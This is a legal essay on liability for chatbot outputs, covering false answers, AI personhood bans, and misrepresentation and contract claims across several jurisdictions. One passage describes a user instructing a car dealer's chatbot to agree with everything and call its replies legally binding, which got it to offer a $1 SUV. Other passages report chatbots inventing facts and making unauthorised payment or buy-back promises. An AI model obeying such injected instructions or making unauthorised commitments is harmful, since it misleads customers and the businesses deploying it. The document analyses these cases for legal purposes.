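Courts attributed the output of automated systems to their users long before chatbots. An early example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), which Sookman cites. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided the case under Kansas law, and Murrah's opinion contains an argument close to Aesthetify's.

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning, he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. The office entered the payment into its computer, which automatically reinstated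 the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident.

By Monday 6 October, a claims adjuster and two superintendents knew there was a problem. State Farm still posted the reinstatement notice on 10 October and did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that he had no cover for the accident.

The legal issue was waiver. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right only if it knows all the facts and gives up the right intentionally. State Farm said that it had not intended to give up any right and that the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer's processes. Murrah rejected this, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm's employees had known the facts before the notice went out, and the company could not rely on one department's ignorance of what another knew. The reinstatement was also avoidable, because State Farm conceded that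 the payment would never have entered the computer if Dame had reported the accident.

The quotation suits a machine that does exactly what its programmers and operators tell it to do, which was Murrah's premise. A language model fits that description less well, because its operator can give it correct documents and still get a false answer. The decision is good authority that a company cannot reduce its responsibility for human mistakes by passing them through a computer, but it doesn't establish that a company must answer for a false output when nobody made a mistake.

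The case also shows that attribution and knowledge are separate questions. The reinstatement counted as State Farm's act even though a computer had produced it, but the knowledge needed for a waiver came from the company's employees. Nothing suggests that anyone at Aesthetify knew about the false titles before the warning letter, but the German claim did not require such knowledge. Under a rule that does require it, attributing the chatbot's answer to the company would not be enough.

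The Regional Court of Kiel dealt with a more recent automated system in a first-instance judgment of 29 February 2024 (6 O 151/23). According to *Legal monitoring Q4/2024* (2024), a law-firm bulletin, a business information portal had falsely reported that a company had no assets. The portal's own software extracted information from notices that companies must publish by law and used it to answer search queries.

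The Kiel court treated the portal's operator as a direct interferer. The operator said it had not been involved in the automatic process, but the court answered that the operator had deliberately used a wrongly programmed AI. Presumably the operator had chosen the software deliberately but did not know about the error. The court also found that the operator had claimed the data as its own and expressly assumed responsibility for the content. This second reason does not depend on how the software worked, so it would apply even if the operator had no idea how to repair it.

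In both earlier cases, the court could point to a human error, either an agent's incomplete report or a programming fault. The main holding in Hamm goes further, because the judges attributed the answers to Aesthetify without identifying anyone's mistake. They identified a mistake only in their fallback reasoning, where they cited the failure to guard against an obvious question.

### Does a later repair prove earlier control?

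The Hamm judges inferred from changes Aesthetify made after the complaint that the company had controlled its chatbot in April 2025. This inference risks some hindsight bias, since many problems look easy to prevent once somebody has described them.

The inference supports one conclusion, that Aesthetify could have restricted what the chatbot said about specialist titles before anyone complained. Instructions and word filters are ordinary chatbot features, and nothing in the judgment suggests that they became available only after the warning letter.

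The filter is much weaker evidence that Aesthetify could have ensured accurate answers. The company knew which word to filter because the association had told it. Before that, it would have had to work out which of the many subjects a patient might raise needed a safeguard. The filter is also imprecise. It may suppress the truthful statement that a colleague is a *Facharzt*, and it could miss a different word for the same qualification. The filter shows only that the company could control a topic once someone had identified it.

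Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant may not use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent, but may use it to prove control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point. The rule does not apply in Germany, but the Hamm judges largely kept to the same distinction. For attribution, they used the repair to show control. In their fallback argument, they used it to show that prevention was easy and gave separate reasons why the error was foreseeable. They probably underestimated the effort, because finding out in advance which filters a chatbot needs takes much more work than adding one.

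A more serious difficulty is that the control test will rarely excuse a deployer. Aesthetify could switch its chatbot off, and did so as soon as it received the complaint. Most companies with a chatbot on their website can do the same. The test also doesn't identify a single responsible business. If Curia Consulting did the reprogramming, it had at least as much technical control as Aesthetify, and the developer of the underlying model could presumably have changed the chatbot's behaviour too. Aesthetify differed from both in that the chatbot was answering Aesthetify's patients, on its website, to promote its treatments.

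If control were the only reason for attribution, a clinic that bought a chatbot with no adjustable settings would have a better defence than one that had paid for detailed instructions and filters. The Hamm judges reduced this problem by endorsing a wider formula from the legal commentaries, under which an operator is responsible because it has sufficient influence over the system and sets it in motion. A clinic that can't correct its chatbot can still decide not to use it. Härting summarises the test as requiring that the company be responsible for the tool and able to influence it sufficiently, which leaves more room for argument about a chatbot that the deployer can only switch on or off.

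Courts can also reach the same result by asking whether the company presented the answer as its own. Rivers came close to this when he relied on the chatbot being part of Air Canada's website, and the Kiel court used it as an additional reason. The Regional Court of Hamburg seems to have relied on it in an interim decision of 23 September 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court prohibited xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, from spreading a false statement about the association Campact through the "@grok" account on X. According to the abstract published with LG Hamburg (2025), xAI was liable for the AI's statements because of how the company had presented them on its account.

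Presentation is the better test for most customer-service chatbots. A patient on Aesthetify's website can see that the clinic is offering answers about its own doctors, but cannot see who can edit the chatbot's instructions. The test also explains why the clinic, not Curia Consulting, made the statement. It doesn't depend on whether anyone later fixes the chatbot, so a company would gain nothing by leaving a faulty one alone.

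The answer is less certain when a company passes on information about other people and names its sources. LG München I (2026) treated a search engine's AI-generated overviews as the operator's own content. Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application over AI-generated content about imitation perfumes.

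## Laws that bar blaming the AI, and the case for AI legal personhood

Rivers and the Hamm judges rejected the separate-entity defence under general law, without relying on an AI statute. California and Utah now have statutes that stop companies from blaming the AI, although neither statute makes a company liable for everything its chatbot gets wrong.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective January 2026. When someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule therefore applies to the deployer, the supplier and the developer of the underlying model.

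A system counts as AI under the section if it can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A language model clearly meets this definition, but a scripted chatbot arguably does not, so the section might not have applied to Air Canada's chatbot. This gap matters little in practice, because a company can hardly call a reply autonomous if a person wrote it.

### What a Californian company can still argue

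Subdivision (c) of the section preserves every other defence. A defendant may present evidence about causation (whether the AI's output led to the loss), foreseeability (whether a reasonable company would have expected such harm) and comparative fault (whether someone else was partly to blame).

The Senate added this subdivision late, in September 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill might stop a defendant from presenting any evidence about an AI system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The committee's staff thought the original wording already allowed such evidence, but the amendment made this explicit.

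Suppose a furniture shop in Sacramento accepts returns for 14 days, but its chatbot tells a customer that she has 60. On day 30, the shop refuses to take back her sofa, and she sues for negligent misrepresentation. The shop first argues that the language model, not an employee, made up the answer and so caused her loss. Section 1714.46 bars this argument. The shop then uses the chat log to show that she first asked about returns on day 20. She had already bought the sofa and missed the deadline, so a correct answer would not have helped her. The section permits this argument about causation, and the shop wins.

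If she had asked before buying, the shop would need a different argument. It might show that its supplier had loaded another retailer's returns policy into the chatbot, which would be evidence of comparative fault. This could help the shop recover money from the supplier, but it probably wouldn't reduce the customer's award, because California generally makes each wrongdoer liable for all of a claimant's economic loss.

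Foreseeability is harder, because a company can use the same facts for a barred argument and a permitted one. It cannot argue that its chatbot's unpredictable behaviour, rather than the company, caused the harm, but it can argue that the behaviour was so unpredictable that no reasonable company would have guarded against it. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis for members of the Assembly, obscures this distinction by describing the claim that an AI system acted unforeseeably as one the bill is meant to foreclose. The amended text expressly allows evidence of foreseeability, and a court should follow the text rather than the analysis.

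Another example in the same analysis better shows what the law changes. A software company skips safety tests to save money, and its navigation system then accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. Without the new law, the company might argue that the system's "decision" was an independent cause, a separate event that breaks the link between the company's carelessness and the injury. The law bars that argument, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the design or testing was flawed.

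TechNet also feared that the law would impose strict liability. The final text doesn't support that reading. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that it would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases.

The section also does not settle whether a chatbot's answer is the company's statement. It removes an excuse but has no equivalent of the Hamm control test, so a claimant suing over a false statement must still show that the company made it. A judge would probably treat "the chatbot said it, not us" as a version of the barred argument, but the drafters had physical injuries and harm to children in mind as much as false answers.

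Few defendants had tried the autonomy defence before California abolished it. The Assembly's analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" and says companies had relied on other defences, such as free speech or the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. The Senate committee knew of no case in which the autonomy defence had succeeded. Its only example of an attempt was *Moffatt*. The committee quoted a BBC article that attributed the words "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, though they were Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

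### Utah's rule for consumer protection cases

The Utah Legislature (2024) had earlier barred companies accused of breaking certain consumer laws from defending themselves by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with the violation. The rule is now in section 13-77-102 of the state code, part of the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

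Utah's rule is narrower than California's. It applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it doesn't help a customer who brings an ordinary negligence claim. It also covers only systems that produce "non-scripted outputs". But it deals directly with statements, and a judge doesn't have to work out what it means for a machine to cause harm autonomously.

Suppose a phone shop in Provo sells a reconditioned phone, and its chatbot tells the buyer that the phone is new. The Division brings a case for deceptive selling. The shop replies that a language model wrote the sentence, but section 13-77-102 rules out that defence. The shop then points out that its chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. Utah's safe harbour (a conditional exemption) for chatbots that do this protects a company only against the charge of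 failing to tell customers they are dealing with AI, so it doesn't excuse the false description.

The shop's third argument is that it did not know about the chatbot's false statement. Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act lists deceptive practices, including passing off used goods as new, and a seller commits one only by acting knowingly or intentionally. Nothing in section 13-77-102 treats the shop as having known. If the shop's own listing was correct, nobody had complained before, and the shop fixed the chatbot as soon as it heard, it has a good chance of defeating this charge. The State Farm case raised the same difficulty about knowledge.

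The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would address this difficulty for torts, the civil wrongs for which people can claim damages. A court would ask whether a person who did the same thing in similar circumstances would have had the state of mind the tort requires. If so, the court would presume that the AI system had it too, unless the defendant proved otherwise. A sales assistant who called a phone new while the correct listing was on the screen would probably be lying, so under such a rule a company could benefit much less from software's lack of intentions. The Vermont General Assembly's bill *H.855* (2026) copies California's rule almost word for word.

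### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them not conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills. Idaho passed the first in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and the environment. North Dakota's ban on AI personhood became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), and Utah's followed in 2024. A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

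The sponsors were concerned about more than liability. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who wanted AI systems to hold public office.

These bans do little to help a customer who was given a false answer. AI systems had no legal personality before the bans, so their main effect, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains, is to stop judges from recognising it in future. A ban would defeat a company's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal person, but not an argument that the chatbot was mere software and nobody had been careless. A ban also rules out one possible claim, that the company is vicariously liable for its chatbot, because vicarious liability requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person.

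Ohio's House Bill 469 would ban AI legal personhood and set rules for who is liable when AI causes harm. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to abolish the "it wasn't me, the AI did it" defence. Under the text in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not bear liability, and "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for any direct or indirect harm from its output. "Owner" includes a company that deploys the system. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects.

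The Ohio bill goes well beyond California's AB 316, which takes away one argument. It names the responsible party and, read literally, does not require that party to have been careless. But the bill is loosely drafted. It doesn't define "user", so a company might argue that a customer who typed a question into its chatbot was a user who had "employed the AI". Its definition of AI is also very wide. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told legislators that it would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

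The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. The Ohio House's *Technology and Innovation* committee page lists three hearings and no vote. In November 2026, Trau reported that the state would probably pass no AI rules before the legislature's December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*).

### The case for a chatbot that can pay

Some lawyers and researchers think the bans rule out a useful tool. The best-known official proposal for legal personhood is in a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 on robots and civil law. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people for damage that robots cause, including treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

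More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it. By October 2020, the Parliament itself had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU instead extended its Product Liability Directive to software.

Scholars remain interested in AI personhood, mostly in limited forms. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. In their view, a legislature could give an AI system only those it needs to make contracts and face sanctions, without deciding whether the system is conscious. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly so that the law can hold them to account.

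Maritime law offers an old precedent for suing a thing. In some cases, a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the debt. This works because a ship is valuable and stays in one place once a court has seized it. A chatbot has neither quality, so a legislature would have to attach assets to it. The legislature could let a company register a chatbot as a legal person only if the company paid into a fund for it or bought insurance for it.

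The Sacramento sofa example shows why this might be attractive. Suppose now that the customer asked about returns before buying, and that the shop had tested its chatbot thoroughly and could not have foreseen the error. She has lost $1,200 because of a false statement, but her negligence claim fails because no person was at fault. If the chatbot had its own fund, she could claim against it by proving that the answer was false, that she relied on it and that she lost money, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The shop, which benefits from using the chatbot, would bear the cost through its contributions or premiums.

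AB 316 leaves this gap open. But in this example the customer is paid from the fund, and a legislature can create a fund without making the AI a legal person. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance for the people they injure without making the car a legal person. A state could likewise make deployers strictly liable for their chatbots' false statements and require them to carry insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund among its options, separately from electronic personhood.

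Personhood would be more useful if an AI system had no company behind it, or had its own goals and could respond to penalties. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge might cut off a law-breaking agent's access to computing power, which would give such an agent a reason to obey the law. But the article concedes that personhood's overall effect on AI behaviour is unclear, and although it opposes the bans, it does not support personhood for today's language models. A shop's chatbot, in any case, operates under the name of a business that the customer can sue.

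### Who would lose if companies could step aside

The main objection to AI legal personhood is that companies would use it to limit what they pay. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument against the European proposal in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). The California Senate committee quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy's similar warning that those who profit from AI might "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation".

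Suppose the shop's chatbot has a fund of $50,000 and gives the same false answer to 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $500. If the chatbot alone is liable, each customer receives $50 of the $500 lost, and the shop keeps its profits. A chatbot can easily repeat one error to many customers, so a fund that looks generous for a single claim may run out quickly. The shop would also have less reason to test the chatbot, since a worse error would cost it nothing beyond the fund, except perhaps a higher premium.

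A legislature could avoid this by keeping the company fully liable alongside its chatbot. The fund would then matter mainly when the company was insolvent or not at fault, and compulsory insurance would cover both situations. But a legislature could also limit liability in exchange for contributions to the fund. The 2017 resolution listed this option for manufacturers, owners and users.

Companies can already attempt something similar by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary with little money. Courts hold the subsidiary's owner liable only in fairly narrow circumstances. The Ohio bill would allow them to do so if someone had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. A law that made chatbots legal persons would need at least as strong a safeguard, and would have to specify how much money is enough for a system that may talk to millions of people.

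### Personhood for the sake of the AI

A different argument for legal status is that AI systems might have interests of their own. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises state legislatures for declaring that AI cannot be conscious while Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". The article is right that a vote cannot settle whether a machine has experiences, but it overstates the effect of such laws when it says they close the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal them.

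Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, criticizes AI personhood and warns that lawyers could build a case for it on the existing rights of business corporations. The warning is about rights such as freedom of speech, which American law traditionally reserved for human beings, not about who compensates a customer.

Existing law treats protection from suffering separately from liability for damages. A corporation can own assets and pay damages, though nobody thinks it can suffer. Many countries ban cruelty to dogs, which can suffer, but a person bitten by a dog sues its owner. If a legislature came to believe chatbots could suffer, it might protect them as it protects dogs, and a company that put one on its website would still be liable to customers for the chatbot's false answers.

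## Misrepresentation and contract claims by users who relied on the answer

The California and Utah statutes remove a defense for the company, but they don't give the customer a claim. Someone who acted on a chatbot's false answer can usually bring a misrepresentation claim, which seeks compensation for a loss the false statement caused, or a contract claim, which seeks to hold the company to what the chatbot promised.

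A misrepresentation claim and a contract claim can be worth very different amounts. Suppose a camera shop's chatbot tells a customer that a £600 camera comes with a free lens worth £200. She buys the camera, and the shop refuses to hand over the lens. If the camera alone is worth £600, she is no poorer for having bought it, and a misrepresentation claim may bring her nothing. If the lens was part of the deal, a contract claim gets her £200. Now suppose a concert hall's chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that parking in the next street is free, and she is fined £80 for parking there. The hall promised her nothing, so she has no contract claim, but a misrepresentation claim could recover the £80 she lost by relying on the false statement.

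In *Moffatt*, the difference was hard to see because the compensation roughly equaled the discount the chatbot had described. This may be why people often describe it as a case about a broken promise. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, for example, says that Air Canada could not get out of the promise its AI had made. Rivers awarded damages for a careless statement rather than enforcing a promise.

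### Three tests for a false statement

Rivers used the general Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation. American courts often start from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Each state's courts decide how much of the summary to follow. Under section 552, a business that supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions" is liable for financial loss if it did not take reasonable care and the other person justifiably relied on the information.

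In England and Wales, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 applies when one party to a contract made a false statement that led the other to enter into it. The party that made the statement must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract.

| | Test in *Moffatt* | Section 552 | Section 2(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty of care | Businesses that supply information to guide others' business transactions | The other party to the contract |
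| Burden of proof on care | Claimant must prove carelessness | Claimant must prove carelessness | Defendant must prove reasonable belief |
| Damages | Put the claimant where they would have been without the statement | Cover money lost through reliance, but not the expected benefit of the deal | Follow the rules for fraud, which can include unforeseeable losses |

### Why an American Moffatt might lose

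DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that no US court appeared to have decided a case like *Moffatt* or the Hamm case, and no later ruling has been found. But a small-claims judgment could easily go unreported.

In a July 2026 complaint, a Californian business owner alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice. The owner had relied on ChatGPT for confidentiality agreements that turned out to be defective, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). A court could decide the misrepresentation claim by looking at what OpenAI said about its product, without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers count as OpenAI's statements.

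Moffatt's claim would probably have failed in the United States because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 prevents states from enforcing their own laws on airlines' prices, routes and services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the Act blocked passengers' claims under a state consumer fraud law, but not their claim that the airline had broken its own contract. A US passenger in Moffatt's position would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot's answer was a promise. The airline would presumably cite a clause like Air Canada's rule 5(J), under which no agent, servant or representative can change the contract.

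Customers of other companies may struggle to show that those companies owed them a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt one on the basis that he was its customer. In New York, that is not normally enough. The state's highest court held in *Kimmell v. Schaefer* (1996) that only people with unique or specialised expertise, or in a special position of confidence and trust, are liable for negligent misrepresentation. A clinic whose chatbot describes a treatment might meet this test. A furniture shop whose chatbot misstates its returns policy probably wouldn't, although the customer could reasonably argue that the shop has specialised expertise in its own policy.

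The type of loss is another obstacle. Moffatt paid extra for tickets but suffered no injury or property damage, so his loss was purely economic, and US states limit negligence claims for such losses in various ways. Illinois makes an exception for negligent misrepresentation, but only against those in the business of supplying information to guide others in their business dealings. That may include an accountant, but most likely not a shop that answers questions in order to sell sofas. The American Law Institute's newer 2020 restatement on economic harm starts from the rule that there is no negligence claim for economic loss arising from the negotiation or performance of a contract between the parties. That rule covers a customer who asks a shop's chatbot a question and then buys from the shop.

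The usual justification for these limits is that people who make a contract can decide who bears which risks. That is persuasive when two companies negotiate a supply agreement over several weeks, but much less so when a customer reads a chatbot's answer and clicks "buy", because she had no opportunity to negotiate.

Section 552 also uses the phrase "business transaction", which may not cover a flight to a grandmother's funeral. A court that read the phrase literally could reject the claim on that ground alone.

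Even a customer who overcomes these obstacles has to prove that the company was careless. A better-prepared defendant than Air Canada would produce test results. The customer would then need the company's internal records and probably an expert to explain them, which would cost too much to justify suing over a $650 loss.

Misrepresentation also generally requires a false statement of fact, and not every chatbot error is one. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a car owner said the insurer had promised to pay for repairs once they were finished and then refused. A California appeal court held that a promise made carelessly, without any intention to deceive, is not negligent misrepresentation. The answer in *Moffatt* would count as a statement of fact, because it described a refund policy as already in place. If the chatbot had written "we will refund you $380", the customer would probably need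 a contract claim.

### The English statute and its awkward defence

Section 2(1) avoids most of these difficulties. The claimant does not have to prove a duty of care and can recover pure economic loss, and the company has to prove that it reasonably believed the statement was true.

That defence is hard to use when a chatbot has misstated the company's own rules. Air Canada had published the correct bereavement policy, so it could hardly have proved that it believed passengers could apply after travelling. It may well not have known what the chatbot was telling people, but the defence under the Act depends on whether the company believed the facts stated, not on whether it was careful with its software.

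*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), an English case about barges, shows how demanding the test can be. The owners' manager told a customer that two barges could carry 1,600 tonnes each. He remembered the figure from Lloyd's Register, a standard reference work, but the register was wrong. The correct figure, 1,055 tonnes, was in shipping documents he had seen. A majority of the Court of Appeal held that the owners had not proved reasonable grounds for the manager's belief. The manager did at least believe the figure he gave, whereas a company that knows its refund window is 14 days cannot claim it believed its chatbot's statement that the window is 60 days.

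According to the summary in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that a court assessing negligence should focus on careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than on the output itself. This makes sense for an ordinary negligence claim but fits the statutory defence badly, because a company could test its chatbot for months and still never have believed the false answer. A judge who wanted to reward careful testing would have to stretch the words of the Act, perhaps by treating a reasonable belief that the chatbot was reliable as a reasonable belief in whatever answer it gave.

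An English claimant must also show that the company made the statement. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat statements by a business's website chatbot as made by the business or on its behalf. But it thinks someone who merely passes on text as AI-generated output, with no knowledge or belief about its content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

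Since 2014, the Act has also barred damages under section 2 where a consumer has a right to redress for the same conduct under the regulations on unfair trading. Section 2(1) is therefore mostly useful to business customers, such as a small firm that hires a van after a chatbot misstates the mileage limit. A bereaved passenger would usually have to rely on the consumer rules.

Someone who has no contract with the company, like the visitor with the parking fine, has to bring an ordinary negligence claim. English courts have allowed such claims for pure economic loss since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), but usually only where the defendant took on responsibility for the accuracy of what it told the claimant. It is unclear how far a chatbot's own words can extend that responsibility. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* describes two extremes. At one, a court would look only at the contract terms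 and the provider's fixed warnings. The article criticises this as too limited, because it would be odd if a human adviser who gave detailed legal advice for a fee could avoid any duty with a general disclaimer. At the other, a court would hold that a provider takes on responsibility for legal or medical advice as soon as its chatbot starts giving it.

Liability can also depend on how specialised the system is. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely, in many circumstances, to be liable for foreseeable harm. A chatbot that answers questions about one company's products is much closer to such an application than to a general-purpose model.

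### When the answer looks like an offer

To win in contract, a customer has to show that the company agreed to be bound. Common-law courts decide this by asking what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have thought the company meant, so a claim can succeed even if no employee had the particular deal in mind. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left contract formation out of its consultation, so the taskforce offers little help here.

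*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that businesses should answer for the promises their customer-service chatbots make, and that agency law is the right way to hold them responsible. Agency law does not strictly apply to a chatbot, because a legal agent has to be a person, but a court could borrow its rule on apparent authority to protect customers. The barrister Hoyle borrowed that rule when discussing *Moffatt*.

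The best-known chatbot promise shows the limits of this protection. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV that cost more than $50,000, and said his maximum budget was $1. The chatbot agreed and added that this was a legally binding offer. Bakke posted screenshots online, the dealer took the chatbot down, and nobody sued.

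The episode is closer to the opposite of *Moffatt*, although Automotive AI Summit, a trade newsletter, treats it as making the same point, that a dealer has to stand by its chatbot's offers. Bakke knew that the dealer did not mean to sell a new car for a dollar, and he had dictated the words about a binding offer. No reasonable person in his position would have thought the dealer was agreeing to anything. Common-law courts have long refused to let buyers snap up offers they must know are mistaken. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a London seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per skin, which cut the price by about two thirds. The buyer could not enforce the deal, because anyone in the trade would have seen the mistake.

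A misrepresentation claim over the Tahoe would fail too, since Bakke did not believe the chatbot and lost nothing.

A buyer who acts in good faith has a much stronger claim but can still lose. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error caused a Californian dealer's advertisement to list a used Jaguar worth about $38,000 at $25,995. Brian Donovan had no reason to suspect a mistake and offered to pay the advertised price. The California Supreme Court held that the two had made a contract but let the dealer cancel it, because the mistake was genuine and enforcing a price almost a third too low would have been unconscionable. The dealer had not checked the proofs properly, but the court did not consider this serious enough to deny relief.

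*Donovan* weighs against the view that companies should always honour their chatbots' offers. A dealer whose chatbot misprices a car could argue that this is the same kind of honest mistake as the newspaper's misprint. The customer could reply that, unlike a dealer caught out by a single misprint, a company that uses a language model to quote prices has accepted in advance that some will be wrong. That reply seems good, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

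A Canadian dispute from 2026 came closer to testing the point. BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered to buy back a customer's car for C$27,162.79. According to Automotive AI Summit, Quinn had picked up the outstanding balance on the customer's loan from the conversation and treated it as the price. An employee phoned to withdraw the offer. After the customer objected and the broadcaster CBC started asking questions, the dealer agreed to pay the original amount. Its sales manager said this was the right thing to do and that only employees would handle buy-backs in future.

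*Moffatt* had not already settled the matter for the dealer, although the newsletter says it had. Rivers's decision does not bind other courts and was not about an offer. In court, much would have depended on whether the customer accepted the offer before the dealer withdrew it, because under the ordinary rules a business can withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted. If the customer had accepted in time, they would have had a respectable claim. The figure was plausible for a used BMW, and the customer had not tricked the chatbot into producing it, though a judge might have asked whether the customer noticed that it matched the loan to the cent. A misrepresentation claim would have been weaker, unless the customer had already spent money because of the offer, for example on a deposit for another car.

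### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, ruled for the company on both a chatbot's promise and a claim for loss in the same case. The judgment's text was not public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons that cites the court's notice. The fullest Chinese account is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), which reprints a report from *People's Court Daily*, the newspaper of China's Supreme People's Court.

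The claimant, named in the reports only as Liang, had used a general-purpose chatbot app since March 2025. The company that ran the app had also developed its language model. On 29 June 2025, Liang, who was the brother of a university applicant according to the news site 环球网, asked about applying to a particular college, and the chatbot described a campus that did not exist. Liang called the chatbot a liar, but it insisted that the campus was real. It said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after Liang showed it the college's official admissions information.

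Liang took the suggestion and sued on 25 July for 9,999 yuan, a tenth of the promised sum. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The court first considered whether the promise was a declaration of intent, which in Chinese civil law is a statement meant to create a legal obligation. Only human beings, legal persons and unincorporated organisations can make one. The chatbot was none of these, so the promise was not binding as the chatbot's own declaration.

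Liang could still have won if the promise counted as the company's. The court gave four reasons why it did not:

- An AI system has no legal standing and so cannot be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate an intention to pay.
- Neither common opinion nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
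- Nothing showed that the company had ever said it would be bound by what the chatbot generated.

The Canadian decision found that the chatbot was not separate from the airline and therefore ordered the airline to pay. In Hangzhou, the finding that AI is not a legal person helped the company, because it removed one way of treating the chatbot's promise as the company's. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot's lack of legal personhood establishes only that the chatbot itself cannot owe the money. To hold the company liable, a court needs another reason, such as the company's control of the chatbot or the way the company presented the answers to customers.

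The first of the court's four reasons would apply to every chatbot, but the others depend on the facts and would be much weaker in a case against a typical deployer. An airline that installs a chatbot to explain its refunds uses it as a tool to communicate its terms, and customers have good reason to rely on the chatbot's answers. Nobody would expect the company behind a general-purpose app to pay 100,000 yuan over the app's mistake about a college, and it is hard to believe that Liang did.

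### Fault and loss in Hangzhou

Liang also claimed compensation for being misled. The court held that the company was liable only if it was at fault, rather than strictly liable like the maker of a defective product, because Chinese regulations classify generative AI as a service, not a product. It added that such a service has no specific purpose against which anyone could inspect its quality, that false information is not usually highly dangerous, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. It also said that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their systems generate.

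The last of these points seems to contradict the Hamm judges' finding that Aesthetify had decisive influence over its chatbot. Differences between the two systems explain much of this apparent conflict. The app Liang used took questions on any subject from anyone, and the court thought it technically unrealistic for the company to check every answer. Aesthetify's chatbot answered questions about one business, and a question about its directors' qualifications was easy to predict.

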